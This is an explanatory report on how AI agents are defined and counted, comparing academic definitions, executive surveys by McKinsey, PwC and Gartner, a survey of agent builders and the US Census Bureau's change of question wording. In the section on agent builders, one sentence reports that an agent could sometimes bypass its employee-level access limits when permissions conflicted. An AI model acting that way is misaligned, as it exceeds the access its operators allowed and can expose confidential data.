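# How AI agents are defined and counted

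## What must be decided before agents can be counted

An AI agent is an artificial-intelligence system that uses tools to take actions towards a goal. A tool is a function that the system's underlying model can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a search of a customer database or a bank transfer. Most recent agents run on large language models, which also power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies, governments and researchers want to know how many agents are in use, but published answers differ widely. In a mid-2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, cited in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents were genuine. *Hacking Moltbook*,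 by the security company Wiz, reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, claimed 1.5 million registered agents.

These figures can all be right because they count different things. The 62% is a share of survey respondents, so an organisation with one small pilot counts as much as one with thousands of agents in daily use. The 130 is the number of sellers left after an analyst excluded those whose products did not qualify. The 1.5 million is the number of registrations on one website, regardless of who or what operated each account.

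### One refund, three systems

Much of the disagreement starts with what qualifies as an agent. Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

If the shop uses a chatbot, a language model reads her message and writes a reply. A good reply might explain the returns policy, mention the thirty-day limit and link to the right form. But the chatbot only produces text, so an employee still has to open the order, decide on the refund and send the money.

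A scripted automation can send the money without an employee. It follows a rule that a programmer wrote in advance: if the order is less than thirty days old, the price is under $50 and the customer has ticked "damaged", issue a refund and email a receipt. The software runs the same steps in the same order every time and doesn't choose anything. If the customer ticks "other" and describes the crack in the comment box, the rule does not apply and her request goes to an employee.

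With a tool-using agent, the shop gives a model a goal (settle this complaint within the refund policy) and tools for looking up orders, viewing photographs, sending messages and issuing refunds. The model chooses which tool to call next. It might look up the order, find that the customer bought two kettles, ask her which one cracked, check her photograph and refund the cracked one. No programmer wrote that sequence, and the next complaint may produce a different one.

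The agent differs from the automation in what determines its next step. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) reviewed existing definitions and found that researchers treat a system as more agentic when a language model drives its control flow, meaning the order in which the program does things. Unlike the chatbot, the agent has write access, meaning permission to change files, records, accounts or other systems rather than only read them. Staufer and colleagues point out that chatbots often cause harm when people act on what they produce, whereas agents can cause it directly. Bad advice from the shop's chatbot does no harm until an employee follows it, but the agent can pay out a wrong refund without anyone else acting.

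Real products are harder to classify. A chatbot that can look up an order but not alter it uses a tool but has no write access. An automation may follow a script but use a language model for one step, such as sorting a customer's comment into a category. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) report that the term still has no widely accepted definition. They quote two company definitions that would classify the refund script differently. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and on a plain reading the script does that. Anthropic's definition requires that language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", which excludes the script.

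### Why a thermostat is an agent

Computer scientists used the word "agent" long before language models existed. The best-known definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which first appeared in 1995. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, they apply the word to anything that one can view as sensing its environment and acting on it through parts that produce an effect, called actuators. This includes software, which receives keystrokes, file contents and network packets as sensory input and acts by displaying things on a screen, writing files and sending packets.

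A thermostat fully meets this definition. Its thermometer senses the room's temperature, and its switch turns the heater on or off, which changes the temperature the thermometer senses next. Russell and Norvig's definition does not require language, planning or any particular number of steps. Kapoor and colleagues also observe that a thermostat qualifies, and Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of teaching slides based on Russell and Norvig's book, lists thermostats beside humans and robots. All three refund systems qualify too, since even the chatbot takes in keystrokes and puts words on a screen. A count based on this definition would include nearly every program, as well as thermostats.

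Russell and Norvig present the idea of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, and they say outright that it does not divide the world into agents and non-agents. They write that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that displays "4" on receiving "2 + 2 =", but that doing so would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. Counting agents requires a dividing line, and drawing one takes an operational definition, which is written as tests that an observer can apply to decide whether something counts as an agent.

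### Properties that come in degrees

Researchers have proposed several sets of properties from which to build such tests. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, chose not to define agency as something a system either has or lacks. They name four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to reach it.
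- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it behaves as if its makers had built or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

Chan and colleagues illustrate degrees of agency with a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, opens the papers, follows the bibliographies and writes up the results. A more agentic system would need only the topic and would find the papers and compile the review by itself, as WebGPT, an early web-browsing model from OpenAI, could do to some extent. Chan and colleagues also separate agency from autonomy. Many factory robots run for long periods with no operator but affect only the product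 in front of them, so the paper classes them as autonomous but without agency. The refund script is similar, scoring high on directness of impact, because it moves money with no human in between, but close to zero on underspecification.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science, including Russell and Norvig's, and derives four dimensions, each with a scale from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and have a causal effect on it. Goal complexity is how far a system can break an objective into subgoals and plan over them. Generality is the range of tasks and domains in which a system works well. The efficacy level depends on both how much a system can change and the environment in which it acts. A system that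 can only observe gets 0 in any environment. A system with constrained powers gets 1 in a simulation, 2 where it affects the world only through human intermediaries, and 3 where it acts on physical objects.

They then rated four systems: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5 as a plain chatbot; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools; and Waymo's self-driving car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
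|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The number of these systems that count as agents depends on which properties the definition requires and at what level. If it requires only autonomy of at least 2, four are agents. Raising that minimum to 3 excludes ChatGPT-3.5, leaving three. Also requiring efficacy of at least 3 excludes AlphaGo, leaving two, and adding a requirement of at least 3 for generality excludes the Waymo car, leaving one.

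The ratings are also less precise than they look. Level 3 of goal complexity is for systems that can break a complex goal into subgoals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 this rating, although they remark that it lacks the reasoning to do this when the goals are complex enough. Another careful rater could have given it a 2. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe their efficacy levels as heuristics, which seems right, and a threshold based on these ratings can't be more precise than the ratings are.

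Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, deal with autonomy alone, and they measure it by what is left for the user to do. (The user may be a person or another AI system.) They take one request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and hold the model, the tools and the computer fixed while they vary the user's role:

- L1, operator: the user plans and runs the research, and the agent suggests search queries, summarises a report on request or completes a line of code.
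- L2, collaborator: the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, they divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- L3, consultant: the agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences. The user can comment, pause the work or request changes, but may have no way to take over.
- L4, approver: the agent returns to the user only when it hits an obstacle, such as a login page, or needs a signature for a consequential step.
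- L5, observer: the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has since adopted the scale for agents that companies build for their own use.

The paper's main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent works at a low level of autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before each action. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which they tie to the tools a system can use. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has the reverse. Counting agents by level is difficult because the level depends on how each agent is configured. If the shop requires an employee to approve every refund, its agent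 works at L4 at most, but a change of settings could move the same product up the scale. Anyone rating the product as sold therefore has to assume a configuration.

Feng and colleagues sketch a way to measure the level. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it misses a target success rate, the evaluator repeats the run with approvals allowed, then with consultation, and so on until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. The procedure takes a lot of work, with up to five rounds per agent. The result also depends on the agent's capability as well as its design, so an agent built to run alone that often fails would be rated below the level it was designed for.

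### The choices behind a number

Behind every published count there are answers to the same few questions, whether or not the publisher wrote them down:

- Which properties does the counter test for?
- How much of each property is enough?
- What is the unit, the thing that the counter tallies?
- How recently must an agent have worked in order to count?
- Who supplies the information?
- If the result is a rate, what is the denominator, and how much weight does each respondent or firm carry?

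The frameworks above help decide which properties and thresholds define an agent. The remaining questions are closer to bookkeeping, but they can change the total more than any dispute about the nature of agency.

The unit counted may be a firm, a product, a configured agent (a model with a particular set of instructions and tools), an account, a running instance (one copy at work), a session (one continuous stretch of work) or a tool call (a single use of a tool). A shop with one refund agent and one delivery agent might have 40 copies of the first and 10 of the second running at noon, which makes two configured agents and 50 running instances.

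- Configured agents: 1 + 1 = 2
- Running instances at noon: 40 + 10 = 50

It is also not always clear where one instance ends and the next begins. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether the house now contains one agent or eighteen. They note that the maker of the Kimi K2.5 model already advertises swarms of up to 100 sub-agents for a single task. For legal liability, which is their concern, they would count copies that pursue the same goals as one agent, because penalizing one copy deters nothing if another can still reach the shared goal. This unit is reasonable for a court but poor for a statistician, since nobody can determine an agent's goals from a usage log. Arbel and colleagues themselves describe isolating coherent agents as an unsolved problem.

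People who assess risk have reason to choose another unit. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses the deployed system, identified by its model and version, surrounding software, tools, credentials, operating environment, accountable owner and the period in which that configuration was in force. If the same product runs in a test environment with read-only credentials and elsewhere with credentials for live systems, it counts as two deployments, and only the one with access to live systems can do much damage.

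The activity window is the period in which an agent must have worked to count as active. Suppose the shop sets up an extra agent for Christmas returns and uses it for three weeks in December. A count taken on 1 March would include that agent with a one-year window but not with a 28-day window. A register that nobody cleans up would list it indefinitely.

A count depends partly on who reports it, because each source has incomplete information. An executive knows about projects with a budget but may not know about agents that employees have set up for themselves. A vendor can use telemetry, the usage records that its software collects automatically. These records are detailed but cover only the vendor's own product, and the vendor may benefit from reporting a large number. Researchers who work from public documents depend on what developers choose to publish.

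Calculating a rate also requires deciding whom to ask and which group to use as the denominator. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) put its question about the extent of agent use only to respondents whose organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function, then restated the answers as shares of the full sample. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 people, if 800 work at organisations that regularly use AI and 400 of those report agents, the rate is 50% of those asked and 40% of the full sample.

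Weighting determines how much each answer contributes to the result. In the same survey, 595 respondents worked at organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion and 1,035 at smaller ones, so large organisations supplied more than a third of the answers, far above their share of the world's companies. McKinsey also found that larger companies were moving much faster from experiments to wide use of agents, so an average that gave every respondent equal weight would be skewed towards large companies. Weighting by firm and weighting by employee can also give very different results. If one firm with 9,000 employees uses agents and nine firms with 100 employees each do not, 10% of the firms use agents, but about 91% of the employees work at a firm that does.

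## McKinsey's survey of executives and a survey of agent builders

The figure of 62% for organisations at least experimenting with agents comes from McKinsey's annual survey on AI. The survey, reported in *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), ran online from 25 June to 29 July 2025 and drew 1,993 participants from 105 countries. Of the participants, 38% worked for organisations with revenues above $1 billion. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's contribution to world GDP, to adjust for differences in response rates.

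McKinsey published both its question and the definition it contained. It asked to what extent respondents' organisations were using AI agents in each of eleven business functions, such as IT, human resources, manufacturing and marketing. It described agents as AI systems based on foundation models that act in the real world and can autonomously plan and execute several steps in a workflow. (Foundation models are large general-purpose models, including the language models behind chatbots.)

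A manager at the online shop could apply this definition to the three refund systems fairly easily. The script doesn't qualify because it has no foundation model, the chatbot doesn't because it only writes replies, and the tool-using agent does. A chatbot that looks up an order before replying is harder to classify. It runs on a foundation model and takes two steps, but the manager would have to decide whether it plans them and whether reading a record counts as acting in the real world. McKinsey set no minimum for planning or acting, so two managers could classify the same product differently.

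Respondents also chose a stage for each function. McKinsey defines four stages of use, in terms that apply to AI generally:

- Experimenting covers any use or early testing.
- Piloting means putting AI to work on a first use case.
- Scaling means extending its use across the organisation. For agents, McKinsey also counts an expansion within a single function.
- Fully scaled means that the organisation has deployed and integrated the technology throughout.

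### Three percentages from one survey

In McKinsey's survey, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, and 23% said their organisations were scaling them somewhere. The share that reported scaling them in any single function was no more than 10%.

The 62% includes the 23% that had reached scaling and another 39% that had only begun to experiment. Nearly two-thirds of the organisations in the headline figure were therefore still trying agents out. Since "any use" is enough for the lowest stage, a company where one team tested an agent for a week could be among them.

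The 23% figure is higher than the 10% figure because it counts organisations that are scaling agents in any of the eleven functions, while the figure for a single function, such as IT, counts only those scaling them in that function. Suppose that out of 100 organisations, ten are scaling agents only in IT, seven only in marketing and six only in human resources. Then 23 are scaling agents somewhere, although no function has more than ten. In the real data, some organisations are counted in more than one function, but most respondents who reported scaling did so in only one or two.

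McKinsey used the same kind of filter as in its 2026 survey, asking about agents only for functions where the respondent had reported regular use of AI. 1,753 participants had reported it for at least one function. The other 240 were not asked about agents, but the percentages count them as people whose organisations do not use agents. Leaving them out would raise the 62% to about 70%. The filter could also miss real agents, since a respondent whose company was testing one in a department with no regular AI use could not report it.

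### The 2026 survey

McKinsey repeated the survey from 4 May to 8 June 2026, with 1,719 participants. Among respondents at organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion, the share scaling agents in one or more functions rose from 27% to 40%. At smaller organisations it stayed at about 22%.

The share of organisations meeting the lower threshold, at least experimenting with agents, changed little over the year. It rose from 70% to 73% at large organisations and from 58% to 59% at smaller ones. This measure, which is the one behind the 62%, counts trials and wider use together, so it doesn't show that many large companies moved from one to the other.

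Part of the gap between large and small organisations may come from the counting rule. A company counts if at least one of its business functions is scaling agents, and large companies tend to have more functions. If each function had a 5% chance of scaling agents, independently of the others, a company with three functions would have a 14% chance of counting and a company with eleven would have a 43% chance.

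- Three functions: 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%
- Eleven functions: 1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 43%

Functions within one company are not independent, so the real effect is probably smaller. Large companies were also ahead when McKinsey asked about individual AI tools across the whole organisation, which suggests that the gap is at least partly real.

The question about tools produced another figure for agents. About two in ten respondents said their organisations had reached the scaling stage with AI agents across the organisation. That figure covers only "other AI agents", which McKinsey listed separately from "software coding agents". A similar share were scaling coding agents, and at large organisations the share was 31%. Coding agents fit McKinsey's own definition of an agent because they write and change software over many steps, but the figure for other agents leaves out organisations that are scaling only coding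 agents.

About 20% of respondents' organisations are scaling agents of some kind if the two groups are identical, and about 40% are if the groups don't overlap.

Respondents may also not have had coding agents in mind when they answered the question about business functions, which include software engineering. McKinsey separates out 92 "high performers", who credit AI with at least 5% of operating profit and describe its value as significant. Among the other 1,429 respondents, 20% said their organisations were scaling coding agents, but no more than 10% reported scaling agents in any one function, including software engineering. Two things may explain part of the gap: IT departments also use coding agents, and McKinsey asked about agents in software engineering only if the respondent had reported regular AI use there. But some respondents probably did not think of a coding tool as an "AI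 agent" when the question gave no examples.

### Other executive surveys

PwC, another consultancy, surveyed 308 US business executives between 22 and 28 April 2025. A third held C-suite posts, and the rest were vice presidents or directors. PwC reports that 79% said their companies were already adopting AI agents, but it did not give the question or define the term alongside the result.

PwC's own commentary gives reasons to read the 79% cautiously. PwC says that many employees are using agentic features built into enterprise software to find information, update records or answer questions, and that reports of full adoption often reflect excitement about what agents could do. Only 17% of the adopters (about 13% of the whole sample) said they had fully adopted agents in almost all workflows and functions, and 68% of respondents said that half or fewer of their employees interacted with agents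 in their everyday work.

Gartner's annual survey of chief information officers (CIOs) and other technology executives gave a much lower figure at almost the same time: 17% of organisations had deployed agents, according to Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*. Gartner (2025) surveyed 2,501 executives in May and June 2025, from all regions and revenue bands and from both the public and private sectors. The figure was 37% in the next round, according to *CIO Planning for 2027* (2026). Like PwC, Gartner published these results without the question or a definition, and it gave no sample size for the later round.

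"Deployed" is a stricter test than "adopting" or "experimenting", and that alone could explain much of the difference between 17% and 79%. Another Gartner survey shows that changing the definition of an agent can greatly change the result, even among the same respondents. In May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 IT application leaders at organisations with at least 250 full-time employees in North America, Europe and Asia/Pacific. It found that 75% were piloting, deploying or had already deployed "some form of AI agents", but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, which Gartner described as goal-driven tools that do not require human oversight. The true gap is wider than these percentages suggest, because only the 15% includes respondents who were merely considering agents.

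| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Definition published | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and colleagues | 1,993 people at all levels, 105 countries | At least experimenting in any function | Acts in the real world, plans and executes several steps | 62% |
| Singla and colleagues | Same | Scaling in any function | Same | 23% |
| PwC | 308 US executives | Company already adopting agents | None | 79% |
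| Gartner, CIO survey | 2,501 technology executives | Deployed | None | 17% |
| Gartner, application leaders | 360 IT application leaders | Piloting, deploying or deployed | "Some form" of agent | 75% |
| Gartner, application leaders | Same | Considering, piloting or deploying | Goal-driven, needs no human oversight | 15% |

Survey results also depend on who responds. Gartner (2025) found that 81% of marketing technology leaders were piloting agents or had already implemented them. Their job is to buy and run marketing software, and many agent products are available for marketing. A CIO answers for the whole organisation and may apply a higher standard before calling something deployed.

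Some of these surveys also asked about plans, which are a poor substitute for use. In the 2025 CIO survey, 64% planned to deploy agentic AI within 24 months, a period that has not yet ended. McKinsey's results on workforce reductions are a reason for caution about such plans. In 2025, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had contributed to a decline.

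### How far to trust executives' answers

Much of this research depends on people who volunteer to answer. Survey companies maintain online panels of people who have agreed to fill in questionnaires, often for payment, and clients can buy answers from members who report a suitable job title. Critics point out that paid respondents have a reason to rush or to claim a title they don't hold. McKinsey and PwC do not explain in their notes on method how they found their participants or whether they paid them, so it is hard to know how far this criticism applies to their surveys.

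A more general problem is that people with something to report are more likely to take part. Suppose that 30% of companies use agents, and that executives at those companies are three times as likely to answer a survey about AI. The survey would find 56%:

- Relative number of answers from users: 0.30 × 3 = 0.90
- Relative number of answers from non-users: 0.70 × 1 = 0.70
- Share of users among the answers: 0.90 ÷ 1.60 ≈ 56%

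If PwC had drawn its 308 executives at random, the 79% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. That margin doesn't account for bias in who chose to answer, and collecting more answers would not remove that bias. McKinsey's weighting by GDP corrects the mix of countries but not any surplus of enthusiasts within each one.

McKinsey's survey also depends on what executives know, because nobody checks the systems they describe. An executive who has bought a product with "agent" in its name may have no reason to doubt the label, even if the product is an example of agent washing (the sale of older chatbots and automation as agents). McKinsey says it surveyed people at all levels, but of the 1,490 respondents in 2026 who used AI in their own work and gave their position, 72% were C-level, other executives or senior managers. Seniority can affect answers. When McKinsey asked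 about the strains of using AI, such as mental fatigue or pressure to take on more work, 31% of executives and senior managers reported at least one, compared with 47% of midlevel managers and individual contributors.

All of these publishers also have something to sell. McKinsey and PwC advise companies on adopting AI, PwC uses its survey page to promote a product for coordinating agents, and Gartner sells research to technology executives. This doesn't necessarily inflate every number. Google Cloud sells tools for building agents, but it found that 52% of executives said their organisations had deployed agents, according to APMdigest's *Google Cloud*, which is well below PwC's figure. Gartner's figure is lower still, at 17%.

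These surveys are arguably still worth using. They are quick and cover many countries, whereas official business surveys tend to be national and can take longer to change their questions. Executives also know about budgets and which projects have spread beyond a pilot. The surveys are better at measuring change than levels. If McKinsey attracts the same kind of enthusiast every year, its 40% may be too high, but the rise from 27% is still evidence of growth. McKinsey separately analyzed the 552 people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, and reports that their answers matched those of the full sample. This makes it less likely that a change in respondents created the trend, although it can't show whether either group resembles companies in general.

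### What agent builders report

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked people who build agents for details that executives usually can't give, such as how many steps an agent takes before someone checks its work. The researchers, from UC Berkeley, IBM Research and several other institutions, surveyed 306 practitioners between July and October 2025 and interviewed the teams behind 20 systems, 14 in full production and 6 in pilots.

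The paper describes agents as systems that combine foundation models with tools, memory and reasoning to carry out multi-step tasks autonomously. The questionnaire used a looser rule, asking how many systems the respondent worked on that they "would personally describe" as AI agents, agentic or assistants. Someone who answered zero could still continue if colleagues or stakeholders called a system agentic. Systems therefore qualified for the survey by their label, and some may be assistants that a stricter definition would exclude.

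Respondents who worked on several systems had to pick one, either the one they knew best or the one closest to production with the most users. Pan and colleagues based their main results on the 86 systems that respondents explicitly placed in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varies a lot. Sixty builders answered the question about steps, and only 35 respondents across the whole survey gave a number of users.

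Pan and colleagues asked how many steps or cycles each system could execute before it needed input from its user. Of the 60 deployed systems, 47% could execute at most four and 68% at most ten. These are upper limits, so an agent that is allowed ten steps may usually finish in three. A user could also be other software, although 92.5% of the deployed systems mainly served people. When Pan and colleagues added prototypes and research systems, the limits rose, with more systems in the "tens of steps" range or with no limit.

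Most of the systems were simple in other ways. In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers had laid out the workflow in advance. One system that handles insurance claims always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent completes each stage on its own but cannot depart from this sequence. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment where automated checks had to pass before any change reached live systems. Fourteen teams used off-the-shelf models with no further training. In the survey, people had written the instructions for 79% of deployed systems, sometimes with help from a language model.

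Many of these systems would be borderline under other definitions, which affects how agents are counted. McKinsey's definition mentions autonomous planning, and the insurance system executes several steps but does not plan their order. Anthropic requires that models direct their own processes, which would probably exclude the system. Yet its builders call it an agent, and an executive at the same company would very likely do the same in a survey. If the case studies are at all typical, a good part of what executives report as agent use consists of fixed workflows with a language model at each stage.

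Builders can also report what an agent has permission to do. Six of the interviewed teams had restricted their agents to read-only operations. One of these agents investigates failures in computer systems, writes bug reports and proposes a plan of action, but engineers carry out the plan. An executive survey would count it the same way as an agent that makes the repairs itself. An agent with read-only access can still do harm. Of the 29 deployed systems whose builders answered a question on data, 69% retrieved confidential or sensitive information. Another team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, and said that the agent could sometimes bypass those limits when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

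Pan and colleagues say these limits are deliberate. Builders said reliability was their main difficulty, and they dealt with it by narrowing what the agent could do and having people check the results. Of the deployed systems, 52% served the organisation's own employees. The interviewed teams said they often deployed internally first because mistakes there had less serious consequences and experts were on hand to catch them.

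Pan and colleagues warn against reading their results as fixed estimates of how common such systems are. They recruited respondents through an agent summit at Berkeley, a meetup on agents in production, an online course and their own professional networks, and they acknowledge that the respondents probably lean towards those networks. People who attend an agent summit may build more ambitious or more careful systems than average, and it isn't obvious which. Most of the 20 interviewed teams were in the Americas, and 15 worked at late-stage or mature institutions. The sample would also tend to miss agents that office workers set up for themselves without engineers.

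Even the figures for steps are uncertain. The 68% figure is based on 60 answers, which would give a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points in a random sample, and this sample wasn't random. The study also ended in November 2025, and a team can often raise its limit on steps quickly by changing a setting once it trusts a newer model. The two kinds of survey can't be combined into a total number of agents, because McKinsey's percentages don't measure how many agents each organisation runs, and two colleagues who answered the builders' survey could have described the same system.

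## The US Census Bureau's change of wording

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey measures how many businesses use AI of any kind, but it does not count agents. It is still relevant to counting them because the official rate of AI use nearly doubled after the Bureau changed a few words in its main AI question in November 2025.

The Bureau samples about 1.2 million nonfarm businesses with employees, splits them into six panels and asks each panel to respond once every 12 weeks for a year (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026). Only about 10% of businesses responded in the winter of 2025–26, but that was still about 117,000, compared with 1,719 people in McKinsey's 2026 survey. Non-response can bias this survey too, but many of its questions concern revenue, staff and prices, so AI enthusiasts have less reason to take part than in a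 survey about AI.

### The old question and the new one

Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use "in any of its business functions". The two-week period and the examples of AI stayed the same.

Suppose the online shop's only AI is a model that drafts marketing emails. A careful owner would probably have answered no under the old wording, because the shop sells kettles and the emails are not part of producing them, but she would answer yes under the new wording. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) confirms that the Bureau framed the original question around production rather than simple tasks like drafting emails.

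The U.S. Census Bureau planned to test a new set of AI questions before running them, using at most 30 cognitive interviews over two rounds. In cognitive interviews, researchers go through a draft questionnaire with a few respondents and ask how they understood it. Under the Bureau's *Cognitive Interviewing Protocol* (2024), interviewers would ask respondents what "Artificial Intelligence" and "business functions" meant to them, what they would include or exclude, and whether a colleague would have been a better person to answer.

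The draft for these interviews still asked about "producing goods or providing services". By July 2025, the questionnaire for the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) used the new wording instead. The Bureau had also split production and services into separate items and added examples, such as writing emails, to a question about employees' tasks. These edits suggest that some respondents did not know where to report everyday office use of AI, although the Bureau may have had other reasons.

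The new wording includes uses of AI that the old wording left out, so the figures from before and after November 2025 form two separate series, and a difference between them doesn't reliably show a change in AI use. The break is easy to miss. For example, a chart note on the poster by Bonney and colleagues still defines current use as AI "in producing goods or services".

### Why the jump is not growth

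In the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compares the two series. The old series rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rise from about 5.7% to 9.6% of firms. The new series was at about 18% at the end of 2025.

Allen also gives the jump between the two series for five large industries. In relative terms, manufacturing had the biggest and professional services the smallest:

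- Manufacturing: up 7.5 points, or 159%, which implies a rise from about 4.7% to 12.2%
- Professional services: up 10.6 points, or 47%, which implies a rise from about 22.6% to 33.2%

The reported share of manufacturers using AI more than doubled within a few months, more likely because many already used AI in their offices and the old question left them out than because adoption grew that fast. Bonney and colleagues found that 52% of the businesses using AI used it for sales and marketing, while production was among the functions where they used it least. Law firms, accounting firms and other professional services businesses often sell documents and advice, so the old wording probably captured more of their AI use.

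Some of the rise may still be real. The best way to separate growth from wording is to put both questions to similar groups of firms in the same weeks. Failing that, the old trend gives a rough idea:

- Gap between the series: 18 − 9.6 = 8.4 points
- Three months of growth at the old pace: 3.9 ÷ 4 ≈ 1 point
- Left for the change of wording: about 7.4 points

Growth could have sped up in those months. Allen cites a survey of individuals in which work use of generative AI rose fastest in the quarter to November 2025. But the U.S. Census Bureau's new series then stayed between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May, which would be odd if use had just doubled.

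The new wording also changed which firms appeared to use AI most. In the old series, the rate of use was highest among the largest firms and the smallest, those with one to four employees. In the new series, the smallest firms no longer stand out, and use rises more clearly with size. Large companies are more likely to answer yes to a question about "any" function, as they are to McKinsey's question about agents.

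### How 18%, 41% and 78% can describe the same economy

Allen compares the Census figure with two others from November 2025. One comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks individuals about generative AI, and the other from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions business executives.

| Survey | Who answers | What the percentage measures | Result |
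|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Businesses | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Workers whose employer uses AI | 78% |

The 18% figure is firm-weighted, so every firm counts equally, while the 78% figure is employment-weighted, so each firm counts in proportion to its number of staff. A bank cashier who has never used AI is included in the 78% if the bank's marketing team uses it, but not in the 41%.

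Allen attributes much of the disagreement to these units and to the mix of firms in each sample. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56.2% of the workers, and they use AI most. To see how much this can matter, suppose that 43% of those firms use AI and 18% of all smaller firms do. (These two rates are invented.)

- Firm-weighted: 0.991 × 18% + 0.009 × 43% ≈ 18%
- Employment-weighted: 0.438 × 18% + 0.562 × 43% ≈ 32%

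*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which appeared a month after Allen's note, reports that the actual employment-weighted figure from the Census survey is also 32%. Weighting therefore accounts for about 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%. A different mix of firms could not close the gap either, because the survey's employment-weighted rate is only 60% to 70% even among very large firms in information, finance and professional services.

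The rest must come largely from differences in the questions and in who answered them, which Allen also discusses. The Atlanta Fed showed executives a list of seven categories, including robotics, machine learning and text generation, which may have reminded them of uses that a general question would not. Executives may also feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. In the Census survey, 10% to 11% of respondents said they did not know. Even if all of them had worked at firms that used AI, the 18% would have risen to less than 30%. Allen suggests that Census respondents, after years of the narrower question, may still think that only substantial use counts.

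The Census survey probably misses some use by employees. In a separate question, it found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, or 41% when weighted by employment. The weighted share matches the share of individuals who said in another survey that they used generative AI for work, but it should be higher, because not everyone at a firm where workers use AI uses it themselves. The two surveys cover slightly different groups of workers, so the comparison is approximate. The Bureau's own household survey also suggests that some use is missed. Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026) reports that 55% of workers in that survey said in March 2026 that they had used AI for at least one of 11 work tasks.

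European figures show a similar spread. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024, according to Business Forum's *Romanian companies fall behind on AI usage, says Eurostat* (2025). *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, reports on a December 2025 survey for the European Central Bank and the European Commission. About 70% of euro area firms reported some use of AI, including those that were only experimenting, but just 7% called their use significant.

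### What the Bureau means by "virtual agents"

Both versions of the Census question list "virtual agents" as an example of AI, along with machine learning, natural language processing and voice recognition. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* also lists the term as an example, without explaining it.

An earlier questionnaire, the *Proposed Supplement Questions* for the Bureau's first set of extra AI questions, makes the meaning clearer. Businesses could tick "Virtual agents or chat bots" as one technology, with separate options for large language models and for robotic process automation (software that carries out scripted office tasks). A virtual agent in this sense is something customers talk to, such as the shop's chatbot, and it doesn't need to be able to take actions. The shop's tool-using agent might fit the same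 box because it also talks to customers, but an agent that repairs software overnight would not obviously fit.

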